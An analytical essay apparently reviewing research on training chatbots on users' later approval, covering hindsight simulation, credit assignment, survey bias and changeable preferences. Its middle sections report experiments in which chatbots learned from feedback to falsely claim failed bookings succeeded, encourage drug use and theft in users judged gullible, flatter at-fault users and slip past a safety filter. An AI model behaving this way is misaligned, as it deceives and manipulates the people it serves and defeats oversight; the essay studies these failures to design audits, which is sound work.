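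In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues write that they want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. They also want people to leave a conversation feeling better off. That would be a poor test on its own, because the man with the coffee van left his conversation elated. The constitution adds a longer-term standard, that people should generally feel Claude has had a good effect on their lives.

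Neither company seems to have published a regular measure of whether users later endorse their conversations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports how often people use ChatGPT and for how many kinds of task, which are measures of engagement and retention. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, comes closer. It found that users' well-being tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI, such as how deliberately they used it, than to how much they used Claude. This is another reason to distrust time spent as a measure. But people who are doing well may find it easier to use AI deliberately, and a link between use and well-being can't show which conversations people were later glad they had.

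Outside researchers Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues built a public test of how chatbots treat people, described in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and had another model judge them. The models showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of the relevant checks but avoided the undesirable behavior in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting people's own learning. In 83% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the automated judge, so the scores fairly summarize expert opinion of the models' behavior, but they include no judgments by people who had to live with the advice.

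### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a way to train on such judgments without waiting for the consequences. They tested it on chatbots that help people choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. In each setting, the customer has three options, all with a price and eight features. The chatbot has access to all the features, while the customer has to ask about them.

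The customer has one firm requirement, and the researchers score each decision by a simple rule:

- buying nothing scores 0
- buying something that fails the requirement scores −1
- buying something that meets it scores the lowest price of any suitable option ÷ the price paid

Suppose a man needs a television with 8K resolution, and two suitable sets cost $1,438 and $1,860. He scores 1 for the cheaper set and 1,438 ÷ 1,860 = 0.77 for the more expensive one.

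Suppose none of the three sets has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot tells him so, and he leaves with a score of 0, perhaps disappointed. A dishonest one tells him that the cheapest set is suitable. He buys it expecting a score of 1 and rates the chatbot highly, but his actual score is −1. His rating depends on what he expects, so training on it would reward the false claim.

Hindsight simulation adds a step before the rating. After the customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, a separate model, called the world model, simulates what happens next, such as whether the television can show 8K films. The rater judges the chatbot after seeing both the conversation and this outcome. Training then proceeds as usual, either with a reward model or directly on pairs of better and worse conversations.

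The world model must not base the outcome directly on what the chatbot said. If its instructions included the claim that the television had 8K resolution, it might describe a happy owner, and the chatbot would again be rewarded for lying. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the instructions, so that the chatbot's words affect the outcome only through what the customer decides to do, as they would in real life.

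This protects against false claims even when the world model is inaccurate, because the chatbot can't increase the world model's errors by talking. It doesn't protect against the model's errors that favor one choice. If the world model wrongly predicts that most coffee vans succeed, a chatbot can get good ratings by steering people towards coffee vans, even while sincerely reporting every fact it has.

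In the simulated shop, one model trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average score fell to −0.71. With hindsight training, the rating was only 0.41, but the customers' score rose to 0.18. The score was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model also served as the world model. Hindsight training in the shop also raised another model's average accuracy on a set of tests for made-up facts from 0.44 to 0.50, but barely changed its tendency to bend to users' preferences.

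Most of these results use what the researchers call partial hindsight, in which the customer learns only about the product he bought. The chatbot can exploit this by leaving out options, since people are unlikely to regret missing one they never heard of. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. He bought it, and since it did have adjustable racks, he learned nothing in hindsight that would make him complain.

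### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of their chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on partial hindsight, on 200 Americans. They used ten shopping problems and assigned ten people per chatbot to each problem. Participants learned what they needed, asked about the feature or the price, received replies the researchers had generated in advance, and bought one of three products or nothing. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something found out whether it met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

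| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost the same. Afterwards the ratings differed by about 0.8 SD, far more than almost any effect of changing a feed. Immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on hindsight were related to how well people's decisions turned out, but immediate ratings of the other chatbot had no detectable relation. A company that compared the two only on immediate ratings, much as OpenAI did in its trial, would have had no reason to prefer the one that served people better.

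People with the same problem and chatbot apparently got the same ready-made replies, so the study in effect compares two chatbots on ten shopping problems. The researchers calculated their tiny p-values as if the 200 people were independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Still, the difference is so large and consistent across the ten problems that chance is an unlikely explanation.

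It is unclear how far the result extends, because shopping for a television is an easy case. The researchers told participants what they needed, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted and couldn't change their minds about it. Anyone can check whether a screen has 8K resolution. The outcome came within a five-minute session and didn't depend on luck. Participants also had no money at stake, so they had little reason to talk themselves into liking a bad purchase.

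None of this holds for the coffee van. The man may not know whether he wants an income, independence or a change, and the van could make or lose money for years. Liang and colleagues define a person's full benefit as a sum over time:

U = r(now) + γ × r(next period) + γ² × r(the period after) + …

Here r is the benefit in each period, and γ, a number below 1, gives later periods less weight. Liang and colleagues prove that a rating made in hindsight approaches the full benefit as the rater sees more periods. But if γ is 0.9 per month, the first two months carry only 19% of the weight (1 − 0.9²), and the first year carries 72%. A rater would need a simulation of several years in the coffee trade. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not be enough for long chains of events.

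Simulation has one advantage over waiting to see what happens. A real owner sees only one outcome, and he may blame sound advice when his engine breaks through bad luck. A simulation can produce twenty possible outcomes for the same van and show the rater how many went well, so bad luck affects the rating only in proportion to its probability.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Real people tested the finished chatbots, but during training a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played both the customer and the rater. In the main experiments, it also supplied the outcomes. So the study supports the claim that simulated hindsight can produce a chatbot that real people prefer in hindsight. It can't show what a chatbot would learn from real people's hindsight, which can be influenced by moods and excuses.

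Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against real ones on ten problems from the training data. For each problem, thirty people dealt with two shops and said which they preferred. The simulated customer's preference matched the majority's on all ten problems, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time.

A model that agreed with the majority on only 75% of problems would still match it on ten out of ten about 6% of the time, so the result isn't conclusive. A model can also match the majority while disagreeing with many individuals. If 16 of the 30 people prefer the first shop, a model that picks it agrees with only 53% of them. The description of this check doesn't mention outcomes, so participants probably gave immediate preferences. If so, the check provides little evidence about whether the model can imitate hindsight.

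### Comparisons that already look ahead

Simulated hindsight may be unnecessary if people who compare two replies already think about where each one leads. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people do something like this. The usual method assumes that people prefer whichever stretch of behavior has brought more reward so far. Knox and colleagues assume instead that people prefer the stretch with less regret, in the machine-learning sense. When luck plays no part,

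regret = best value available at the start − (reward along the way + best value available at the end)

The difference in regret between two stretches then determines the probability that a person prefers one to the other, through the same formula that reward models use for differences in score.

In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first car could have gained at most 10 from its starting point, has lost nothing so far and now faces a crash worth −90. Its regret is 10 − (0 − 90) = 100. The second car could have gained at most 5 from its starting point, loses 5 in the scrape and can then gain at most 10. Its regret is 5 − (−5 + 10) = 0. Adding up the rewards so far ranks the first car higher (0 against −5), but the regret model ranks the second higher, as almost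 anyone would.

A fuller version of the formula also accounts for luck. It scores a lottery ticket purchase by the odds rather than the result, so a winning ticket still counts as a bad purchase.

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who compared short drives by a delivery van on a grid. The regret model gave the choices people made an average probability (geometric mean) of about 57%, compared with 54% for the usual model and 50% for guessing. This is a modest improvement, in a game whose rules and payoffs the researchers had taught the participants.

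Of the assumptions Knox and colleagues state, the most important for chatbots is that people can recognize the best choice when they see it. They add that this is less true of people with less expertise. Someone who has run a coffee van would see that praise for the plan leads toward a bad outcome. The man with the savings can't see this, and the chatbot has just told him that the plan is sound. He may consider the future when he compares responses, but he relies on the chatbot's description of it. Liang and colleagues' simulated outcome supplies the knowledge that the regret model assumes people already have.

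In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to step-by-step reasoning. They argue that people judge an unfinished solution by imagining how it will continue and what else the solver could have done. Their method follows the reasoning to a point where someone can check it, then uses the result to reassess the earlier steps. It improved performance on math problems and human preference data. Mathematics suits the method well because a solution reaches a checkable answer within minutes.

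### Thanks for a job not done

A company could also learn from what users write next, without asking for ratings. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small language models practiced shopping and customer service by day and trained at night on the attempts a judge accepted as successful. The experiments used simulated users and covered 127 runs of up to a simulated year.

The main danger was that the judge would mistake politeness for success. One version, which read only the users' requests and reactions, made this mistake with polite remarks from people who were giving up. Three of its five runs collapsed after learning from such remarks on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and four of its five runs stayed close to what the best possible judge would have achieved for two weeks. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by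 day 60 the models were doing no better than models that had judged their own work.

In the customer service tasks, customers saw the conversation but not the company's records, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had done what they asked. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the chatbot. Better interpretation couldn't solve this problem because, as Kongsilp puts it, a reaction carries no information that the user didn't have.

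Waiting to ask people for feedback helps only if they learn something in the meantime. Suppose a woman thanks a chatbot for changing her flight, then discovers at the airport that it didn't. Asking her after that would produce a better training signal than her thanks, but asking her an hour after the conversation, before she had found out, would not.

### One judgment and fifty replies

Suppose the man with the coffee van sends the chatbot fifty messages over a month. The first reply praises his plan, and the others help him write a resignation letter, price a flat white and find a mechanic. At the end, he says he wishes he had never started. Training needs a score for each reply, but he has given one judgment for all of them. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

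A common solution is to give earlier replies less credit or blame than later ones:

credit for reply k = γ^(50 − k) × final judgment

With γ at 0.9, the last reply gets the full blame and the first gets 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6% of it. The chatbot would learn to give worse advice about mechanics but would barely learn to stop praising rash plans. With γ at 0.99, the first reply gets 61%. With γ at 1, all fifty replies get the full blame, including the 49 that did no harm.

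Blaming every reply equally can still work, because most of the error averages out over many users. Suppose the chatbot praises a rash plan for 1% of users in a given month, and 60% of those users' months end in regret, compared with 10% of everyone else's. Replies about recipes appear in everyone's months, so about 10.5% of them get a bad mark. Praise for rash plans gets a bad mark 60% of the time, and a reward model could easily learn the difference.

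It could also learn the wrong lesson from that difference. People with rash plans tend to have bad months whatever a chatbot tells them. If 55% of them end in regret even after hard questions, the praise adds only 5 percentage points. To detect that gap reliably, a company would have to randomly assign about 1,600 of these people to receive praise and another 1,600 to receive questions. If one user in a hundred has such a plan, the company would need about 320,000 users who answer the monthly survey. Without random assignment, the reward model may learn only that conversations about quitting a job end badly, and the chatbot may learn to avoid the subject.

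This explains part of the appeal of immediate signals. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as retention, can be much harder to predict from a model's replies than hearts are. Knox (2023), in *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, points out that engineers usually train language models on comparisons of single replies and then have the model choose the reply with the highest score. If the score measured only immediate reward, this would amount to setting γ to 0 and ignoring the rest of the conversation. The procedure makes sense if people's comparisons already take the future into account. In that case, the people comparing replies have already assigned credit, but only as well as they can foresee what each reply will lead to.

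Hindsight simulation limits the problem by following one conversation to one decision and one outcome. A company could do something similar with real users by finding conversations that led to a single recognizable act, such as sending a message or resigning, and asking about that act later. It could also show the man his conversations from the past month and ask which reply he wishes had been different. He would probably point to the first one, although he might blame the reply about the mechanic because he now knows about the engine.

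Some harms, such as the loneliness in the ChatGPT trial, can't be traced to a particular reply. The company would have to compare whole versions of the chatbot over months, for instance one that sometimes suggests asking a friend and one that never does.

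## How a system could learn to manufacture approval

Training on later judgments works only if those judgments depend on how well things went. But a system can learn to raise approval without helping anyone, even if nobody at the company intends it.

### Four ways to raise approval without helping

A system could change what the user wants. The man with the video app meant to watch for ten minutes. If the feed keeps showing him clips about not feeling guilty for resting, he may come to expect less of his evenings and see two hours of videos as a well-earned rest. He may then say in a survey that he is glad he watched them, even though he is just as tired every morning.

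The system could change what the user believes about the outcome. After the engine fails, the chatbot could tell the coffee van's owner that most new owners lose far more in their first months. If that is false, he approves of the advice only because he doesn't know how badly it turned out.

A system could affect which users give a verdict and when they give it. An app could ask for the verdict just after the funniest clip of the evening. A feed could irritate its unhappiest users so much that they delete the app before the monthly survey arrives.

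A system can also prevent regret by hiding a better alternative. The chatbot might never mention that the man could rent a van for a few weekends before resigning. If the business then barely survives, he sees nothing to regret. Simulated hindsight has the same weakness when it covers only the option the user chose.

Changing someone's wants or beliefs can be legitimate. A good teacher makes pupils want to read, and a good doctor corrects a patient's needless fears. Approval rises in these cases as well as in manipulative ones, so the rise alone can't show whether anyone has benefited.

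### Harmful advisers that people call helpful

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had instructions to help, and others to steer people covertly towards a harmful option.

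In the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases after talking to a manipulative adviser, compared with 13% after talking to a neutral one. Yet 86% of those who had the adviser with the simplest hidden instructions called it helpful, compared with 87% for the neutral adviser. Fewer than one in ten mentioned, unprompted, any sign of an ulterior motive. The trial shows that helpfulness ratings are a poor guide to whether an adviser is manipulative. It doesn't show that training would produce manipulation, because the researchers told the advisers to manipulate people.

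*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Sabour's team in which a hidden objective raised the odds of choosing an inferior option five- to eightfold. It also cites a study of 10,101 people in which a model's tendency to manipulate didn't reliably predict its success. Counting manipulative remarks in chat logs may therefore be a poor way to estimate harm.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

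*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn from user feedback alone to manipulate people. A language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds, in which users confided a bad habit to a therapy chatbot, asked for a booking, asked whether to try something risky such as gambling, or asked about politics.

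Another language model then played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, so 160 conversations produced ten of each label. They trained the chatbot on these labels, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot until its ratings stopped rising.

The chatbot, Llama 3 8B, initially behaved well in nearly all the situations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and theft, leaving out the drawbacks of gambling and agreeing with extreme political opinions. The booking tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to pretend the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by citing the weather. Three versions of another model, Gemma 2, also learned harmful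 behavior.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Few real people would approve of a therapist who encouraged them to steal, so Williams and colleagues next made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot could read notes about each user, like those a chatbot with memory might keep, which described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' bad habits while giving everyone else proper advice.

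The chatbot could also identify gameable users by cues unrelated to gullibility. It learned the pattern even faster when gameable users differed from the rest only in liking red instead of blue. When both groups began with identical messages, it had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

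That last experiment used an even mix of the two groups, and weak clues are less useful when gameable users are rare. Suppose a harmful reply gains 3 points with a gameable user and loses 6 with anyone else. It raises the expected score only if the odds that the user is gameable are better than 2 to 1. In an even mix, a clue that is more than twice as common among gameable users is enough. If they make up 2% of users, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the clue has to be more than 98 times as common among them. The result with 2% therefore depends on clear clues. But a chatbot that remembers months of conversation could combine many weak clues into equally strong evidence.

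### Why the safeguards in the experiment fell short

Williams and colleagues tried mixing examples of safe behavior into the training data. Even when these made up as much as three-quarters of the data, the harmful behavior fell only a little. The chatbot's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity improved, which could give a company false confidence. When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot scored no differently on those tests than it had before training, because it behaved normally with everyone except the users it had learned to single out.

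They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed. In the therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the bad replies, but the chatbot still learned to give them, apparently by extending a pattern in the borderline replies that got through.

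These results show that training on feedback can produce manipulation, but not how often it would in practice. The simulated users' behavior came from a small language model's predictions of what people would do. The booking tool failed every time, and simulated users who tried the risky activity had a good experience by design. Conversations had only one or two exchanges because training became unstable in longer ones. Williams and colleagues didn't test real people because of cost and ethics, but they cite research by Wen and colleagues in which models learned through training to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions.

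All the ratings also came during the conversation. Later ratings would reveal a false booking, but a man the chatbot had talked out of his trip might still say a month later that he was glad he stayed home.

### When a chatbot can't tell its users apart

People rarely tell a chatbot that they are hoping for reassurance. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines what a chatbot learns when it can't see what each user wants. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the emotional reactions of simulated users. Some of these users secretly wanted to hear they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from 0 to 50%. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

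Before training, the chatbot sided with 34% of the posters whom readers had judged to be at fault. Training without any validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by 3 to 4 points. The chatbot remained at least as good at distinguishing these posters from people who had done nothing wrong, but it became more willing to side with both groups.

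Asking for honesty barely protected posters. Across the versions trained with a quarter or half validation-seekers, the share of at-fault posters that the chatbot sided with rose by about 11 percentage points when they asked to hear if they were wrong, and by 13 when they didn't. Someone who wants the truth can therefore get worse advice because other people wanted praise. This fits *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which traces a chatbot's increasing flattery to a bias in the reward that comes from people's preferences.

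When users stated their goals during training, the chatbot mostly targeted those who wanted validation, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. It sided with at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault. A company that checked only its most vulnerable users might catch this targeted flattery, but it would have to check everyone else to notice if the chatbot had become readier to side with users in general.

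Zhang and colleagues also relied mainly on one model and on simulated users. Five of six publicly released chatbots trained for empathy were more likely than their base models to side with at-fault posters who asked for honesty. This is weaker evidence about whether empathy training was the cause, because the chatbots also differ from their base models in other ways.

### Which version of Bob should judge?

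*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a mathematical model of users whose preferences a system can change. It replaces the single fixed reward function of standard models with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the user's state of mind. The system's actions can change θ, so the same action may receive different scores depending on which θ is used to evaluate it.

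In their main example, a system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone. Bob currently gives 10 points to an evening without such material and −100 to an evening with it. As a conspiracy theorist, he would give −100 to an evening without it and 100 to an evening with it. The table adds up the scores for three evenings.

| Who judges | No conspiracy theories | Conspiracy theories every evening |
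|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is on each evening | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

Bob's initial preferences favor leaving him alone, while the other two ways of judging favor converting him. Judging each evening by his preferences at the time counts his objection on the first evening, so converting him doesn't score higher over only one or two evenings. Judging by his final preferences ignores that objection, because the system has changed the preferences used to judge it and he no longer objects. Converting him then scores higher after a single evening, by 100 to 10.

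Carroll and colleagues therefore warn that judging a system by people's final preferences gives it "carte blanche" to influence them. Reflective endorsement has this problem because people give it after the system may have influenced them. The researchers see a similar problem in the usual way of training chatbots, because people compare replies after reading them, when the replies may already have swayed them.

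Optimizing for initial preferences protects Bob only because he started out sensible. If he had been a conspiracy theorist when the company recorded his preferences, the policy that best satisfied them would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who longs to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that optimized for that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

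We also can't tell from the scores which judge is right. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and on the couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is up, she is glad it did. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the feed shouldn't convert Bob needs a reason other than their scores.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing what to maximize and find that each either allows dubious influence or forbids too much. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the user that could come about would be at least as happy with the result as with the system doing nothing. This rule protects Bob but also prevents the system from getting Diana off the couch.

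### Endorsement as a limit instead of a score

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change what people want and try to set limits on how. Their system maximizes an estimate of the user's well-being. Later endorsement is a condition it has to meet:

dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by the user's final preferences ≤ a fixed tolerance

This removes part of the incentive to manipulate. Once dissatisfaction is within the tolerance, the system gains nothing from extra approval, so it has no reason to turn a contented user into a devoted one. But the user still judges the outcome as the person he has become, and Bob will have no complaints if the system has fully converted him. The condition can even make persuasion worthwhile where it wasn't before, as in this invented example with a tolerance of 3.

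| How the chatbot advises | Estimated well-being | Later dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Cautiously | 6 | 2 |
| Pushily | 9 | 5 |
| Pushily, then talks the user into accepting the result | 8 | 1 |

The condition rules out pushy advice alone, which the system would otherwise choose, so the best remaining choice is to give pushy advice and then persuade users to approve of it. This would be acceptable if the system's estimates of well-being were accurate, but it bases them on users' behavior, feedback and language, all of which it can influence.

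Kanwal and Tran add other conditions that address this more directly. One limits how far and how fast a person's preferences may diverge from where they would have gone under a baseline, such as minimal intervention by the system or, in education, a human tutor. This would protect Bob if the baseline meant leaving him alone. But the formula compares average preferences. A company that estimated it across all its users could miss a system that changed a few people a great deal, since moving 2% of users by 50 points changes the average by only 1 point.

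Another condition forbids the system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate when those beliefs shape what they want. It would rule out the false claim about how much other van owners lose, if someone could check it. It wouldn't stop the chatbot from keeping quiet about renting a van, because silence doesn't necessarily make any belief less accurate. Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a sketch, without experiments, and leave others to choose the baselines, measures and tolerances.

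### When harmed users don't answer

A survey can also mislead even when nobody has changed anyone's mind, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't (non-response bias). Suppose 60 of 100 users would rate a product 4 out of 5, and the other 40, whom it has harmed, would rate it 2. The true mean is 3.2. If half of the satisfied users reply but only a quarter of the harmed ones do, the company receives 30 fours and 10 twos, for a mean of 3.5. If all the harmed users leave before the survey, the mean is 4.0.

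Training on this score would reward a system for driving away the people it had harmed. Its score would rise from 3.5 to 4.0, although nobody was better off.

Some evidence suggests that users who give no rating are often dissatisfied. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used customer service chat logs to predict how these users would have rated the service, and found that most were probably dissatisfied. The model learned from people who did give ratings, so its predictions could be wrong about those who didn't. The silent group can also be very large. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a response rate of about 0.6% for a survey inside a product. That survey was also more likely to reach active users.

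Weighting can correct for some of this. *USM* (2024) describes a recommender system that predicts how likely each user is to submit a survey, then weights each answer by the inverse of that probability. In the example, each reply from a satisfied user would count twice and each reply from a harmed user four times, which gives (30 × 2 × 4 + 10 × 4 × 2) / 100 = 3.2, the true mean.

These weights, like those Bakhshi and colleagues use, work only if the company's records distinguish harmed users from satisfied ones. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) also relies on recorded traits to reweight a survey of researchers. Weights don't help when all the harmed users have left, an example of what *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017) calls coverage bias.

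### What safeguards can block

The most direct way to account for missing users is to survey a random sample of everyone who was using the product on a certain date, including those who have since left, and to follow up with people who don't reply. In the example, 40 people reply, with a mean of 3.5. The 60 who don't reply are half satisfied and half harmed, so their mean is 3.0. If interviewers reach a random few of the 60 and also find a mean of 3.0, the company can estimate the mean for all 100 people as 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 3.2. Interviewing 15 people thoroughly may therefore be more useful than collecting hundreds more easy replies. Some former users will still be out of reach, and this kind of sampling doesn't correct for people who are satisfied because of a false belief.

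If an outside organization wrote the survey questions and picked the dates at random, the chatbot couldn't choose a flattering moment or cheer users up the evening before. The interviewers could also describe options that the chatbot had left out, such as renting a van, before asking users for a verdict. But this would penalize some sound advice too, because a better option is easy to find in hindsight. An independent survey also can't undo a month of persuasion, so the van owner would give an outside interviewer the same misinformed answer that he would give the chatbot.

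People who never talked to the chatbot could judge the conversations instead. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually knows nothing about a paid annotator, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. But it can still learn tricks that work on most people.

If the company records a user's goals, it can see when they change. Before the man resigns, he might write down that he wants to match his current income within a year and keep half his savings. If he has lost everything a year later but says he is delighted, somebody should read his conversations with the chatbot. He may have discovered that he cares more about independence than money, or the chatbot may have talked him into believing that. The record can't show which happened, and scoring the chatbot strictly by his old goals would bring back the problem of lock-in. The company also has to ask for his goals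 before the chatbot can influence them, or it will record the chatbot's influence as the user's own view.

A randomly chosen comparison group that doesn't use the system shows how people's wants and beliefs would have changed anyway. If users become much more tolerant of spending long evenings watching videos than similar people without the app, the app is probably the cause. The comparison can't show whether the change is good, as the case of Diana illustrates.

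It can also miss harm to a small share of users. If a chatbot makes 2% of its users worse off by 1 SD, the average falls by 0.02 SD, and a company would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect the drop reliably. If the company knew which users to examine, 16 in each group would be enough. But the experiment with red and blue suggests that the trait that marks vulnerable users could be one no auditor would think to check.

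A company can also keep later approval out of the reward and use it only to audit the system. Training then can't optimize later approval directly, so the system has less opportunity to learn tricks that raise it. Some tricks learned from other rewards will still raise it, though. For example, a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings may learn to reassure people, and those who feel reassured may still approve a month later.

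The protection also weakens if the company audits twenty versions and releases the one with the highest score. If all are equally helpful but some are more persuasive, the company will tend to pick a persuasive one. Using the audit only to reject bad versions selects less strongly for high scores, but a company that keeps adjusting a rejected version until it passes is in effect training on the audit.

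The audit has to include situations where manipulation would occur. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those in the training data, because general tests may not contain the cue that triggers the harmful behavior. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing people who are at fault separately from people who aren't, and including some who ask for honesty. They also suggest reporting the mix of users the chatbot learned from, since that mix alone changed how readily their chatbot told people they were in the right.

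## Whose judgment should count

Audits can show that a system has changed what people want, but not whether the change was for the better. Suppose Ruth spends three evenings a week building a model railway, and an AI assistant helps her plan her week. Her messages often mention that she is tired and lonely, so the assistant suggests a running club, praises her evenings out and stops reminding her about railway society meetings. It never tells her anything false. A year later she has sold the trains, runs twice a week and says she is glad. If the company asked her now, it would rate the assistant highly, but a year ago she would have been appalled at the change.

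### The case for the reflective self

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that desires about their own desires set persons apart. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug, but he also wants to act on his wish to stay clean. When he gives in, he acts on a desire he would rather not have. On this view, if Ruth wished she felt less drawn to the attic, the assistant helped the side of her she identifies with.

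Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than any other. A man brought up to think dancing is sinful may wish he didn't want to dance, though dancing would do him good. Frankfurt later put more weight on whether a person is wholehearted, meaning free of such inner conflict. That doesn't help in Ruth's case, because she was wholehearted about trains and is now wholehearted about running.

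Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein turned a related idea into a policy standard in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge, such as a reminder or a default option, steers people but leaves them free to choose otherwise, and it should make them "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) applies the standard to several invented people. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills but forgets, so his doctor texts him. Ted smokes, wishes he could stop, and does so after seeing graphic warnings on the packet. The standard is easy to apply in these cases because both men wanted the result beforehand.

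Mary's case is harder. Her default health plan is cheap and she likes it, but if the default had been an expensive plan with better coverage, she would have liked that instead. Sunstein accepts that the standard gives no basis for choosing between the two plans, although it would rule out a plan she came to dislike. He thinks choosing between them requires asking directly which plan does more for her welfare.

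Ruth could be in any of these positions. If she had been saying for months that she wanted to get out more, the assistant was like Luke's doctor. If she had tried and failed to leave the attic by ten, it was like Ted's warnings. But if she had never questioned her hobby, she was like Mary, and the assistant might instead have coaxed her into building a bigger railway and left her just as glad.

It therefore matters how many people recognize that they have a self-control problem. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had some issue of self-control. In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, Sugden (2017) objects that a problem of any size, in any area of life, would count. He also points out that the question began with "Many people believe", which is a nudge.

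Sugden prefers to look at how many people use tools for restraining themselves. He cites a British betting firm whose 2.7 million online customers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. That is about 0.1% of customers a week, or at most 6% over a year at the same rate. The true share with a problem is probably higher, since people who don't recognize their problem don't ask for locks. Still, a company that assumed 70% of its users wanted help restraining themselves would be relying on a question that is very easy to say yes to.

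### Is there a rational self underneath?

Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they doubt that such an agent exists.

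In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug first and then asked what they would sell it for valued it at $7.12. Nobody has a good reason to value a mug at twice as much because of how the question is put. But we can't tell from this whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

To test the idea of an inner agent, Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. If Joe has a hidden true preference, SuperReasoner should reveal it by choosing the same dish wherever it is on the counter.

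SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But no known formula combines health and enjoyment into a single score, so his reasoning may not settle the choice. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to the dish at the front, and taking it breaks no rule of logic. He could adopt a fixed preference to be consistent, but it would be arbitrary, and hardly a preference that had been hidden in Joe all along.

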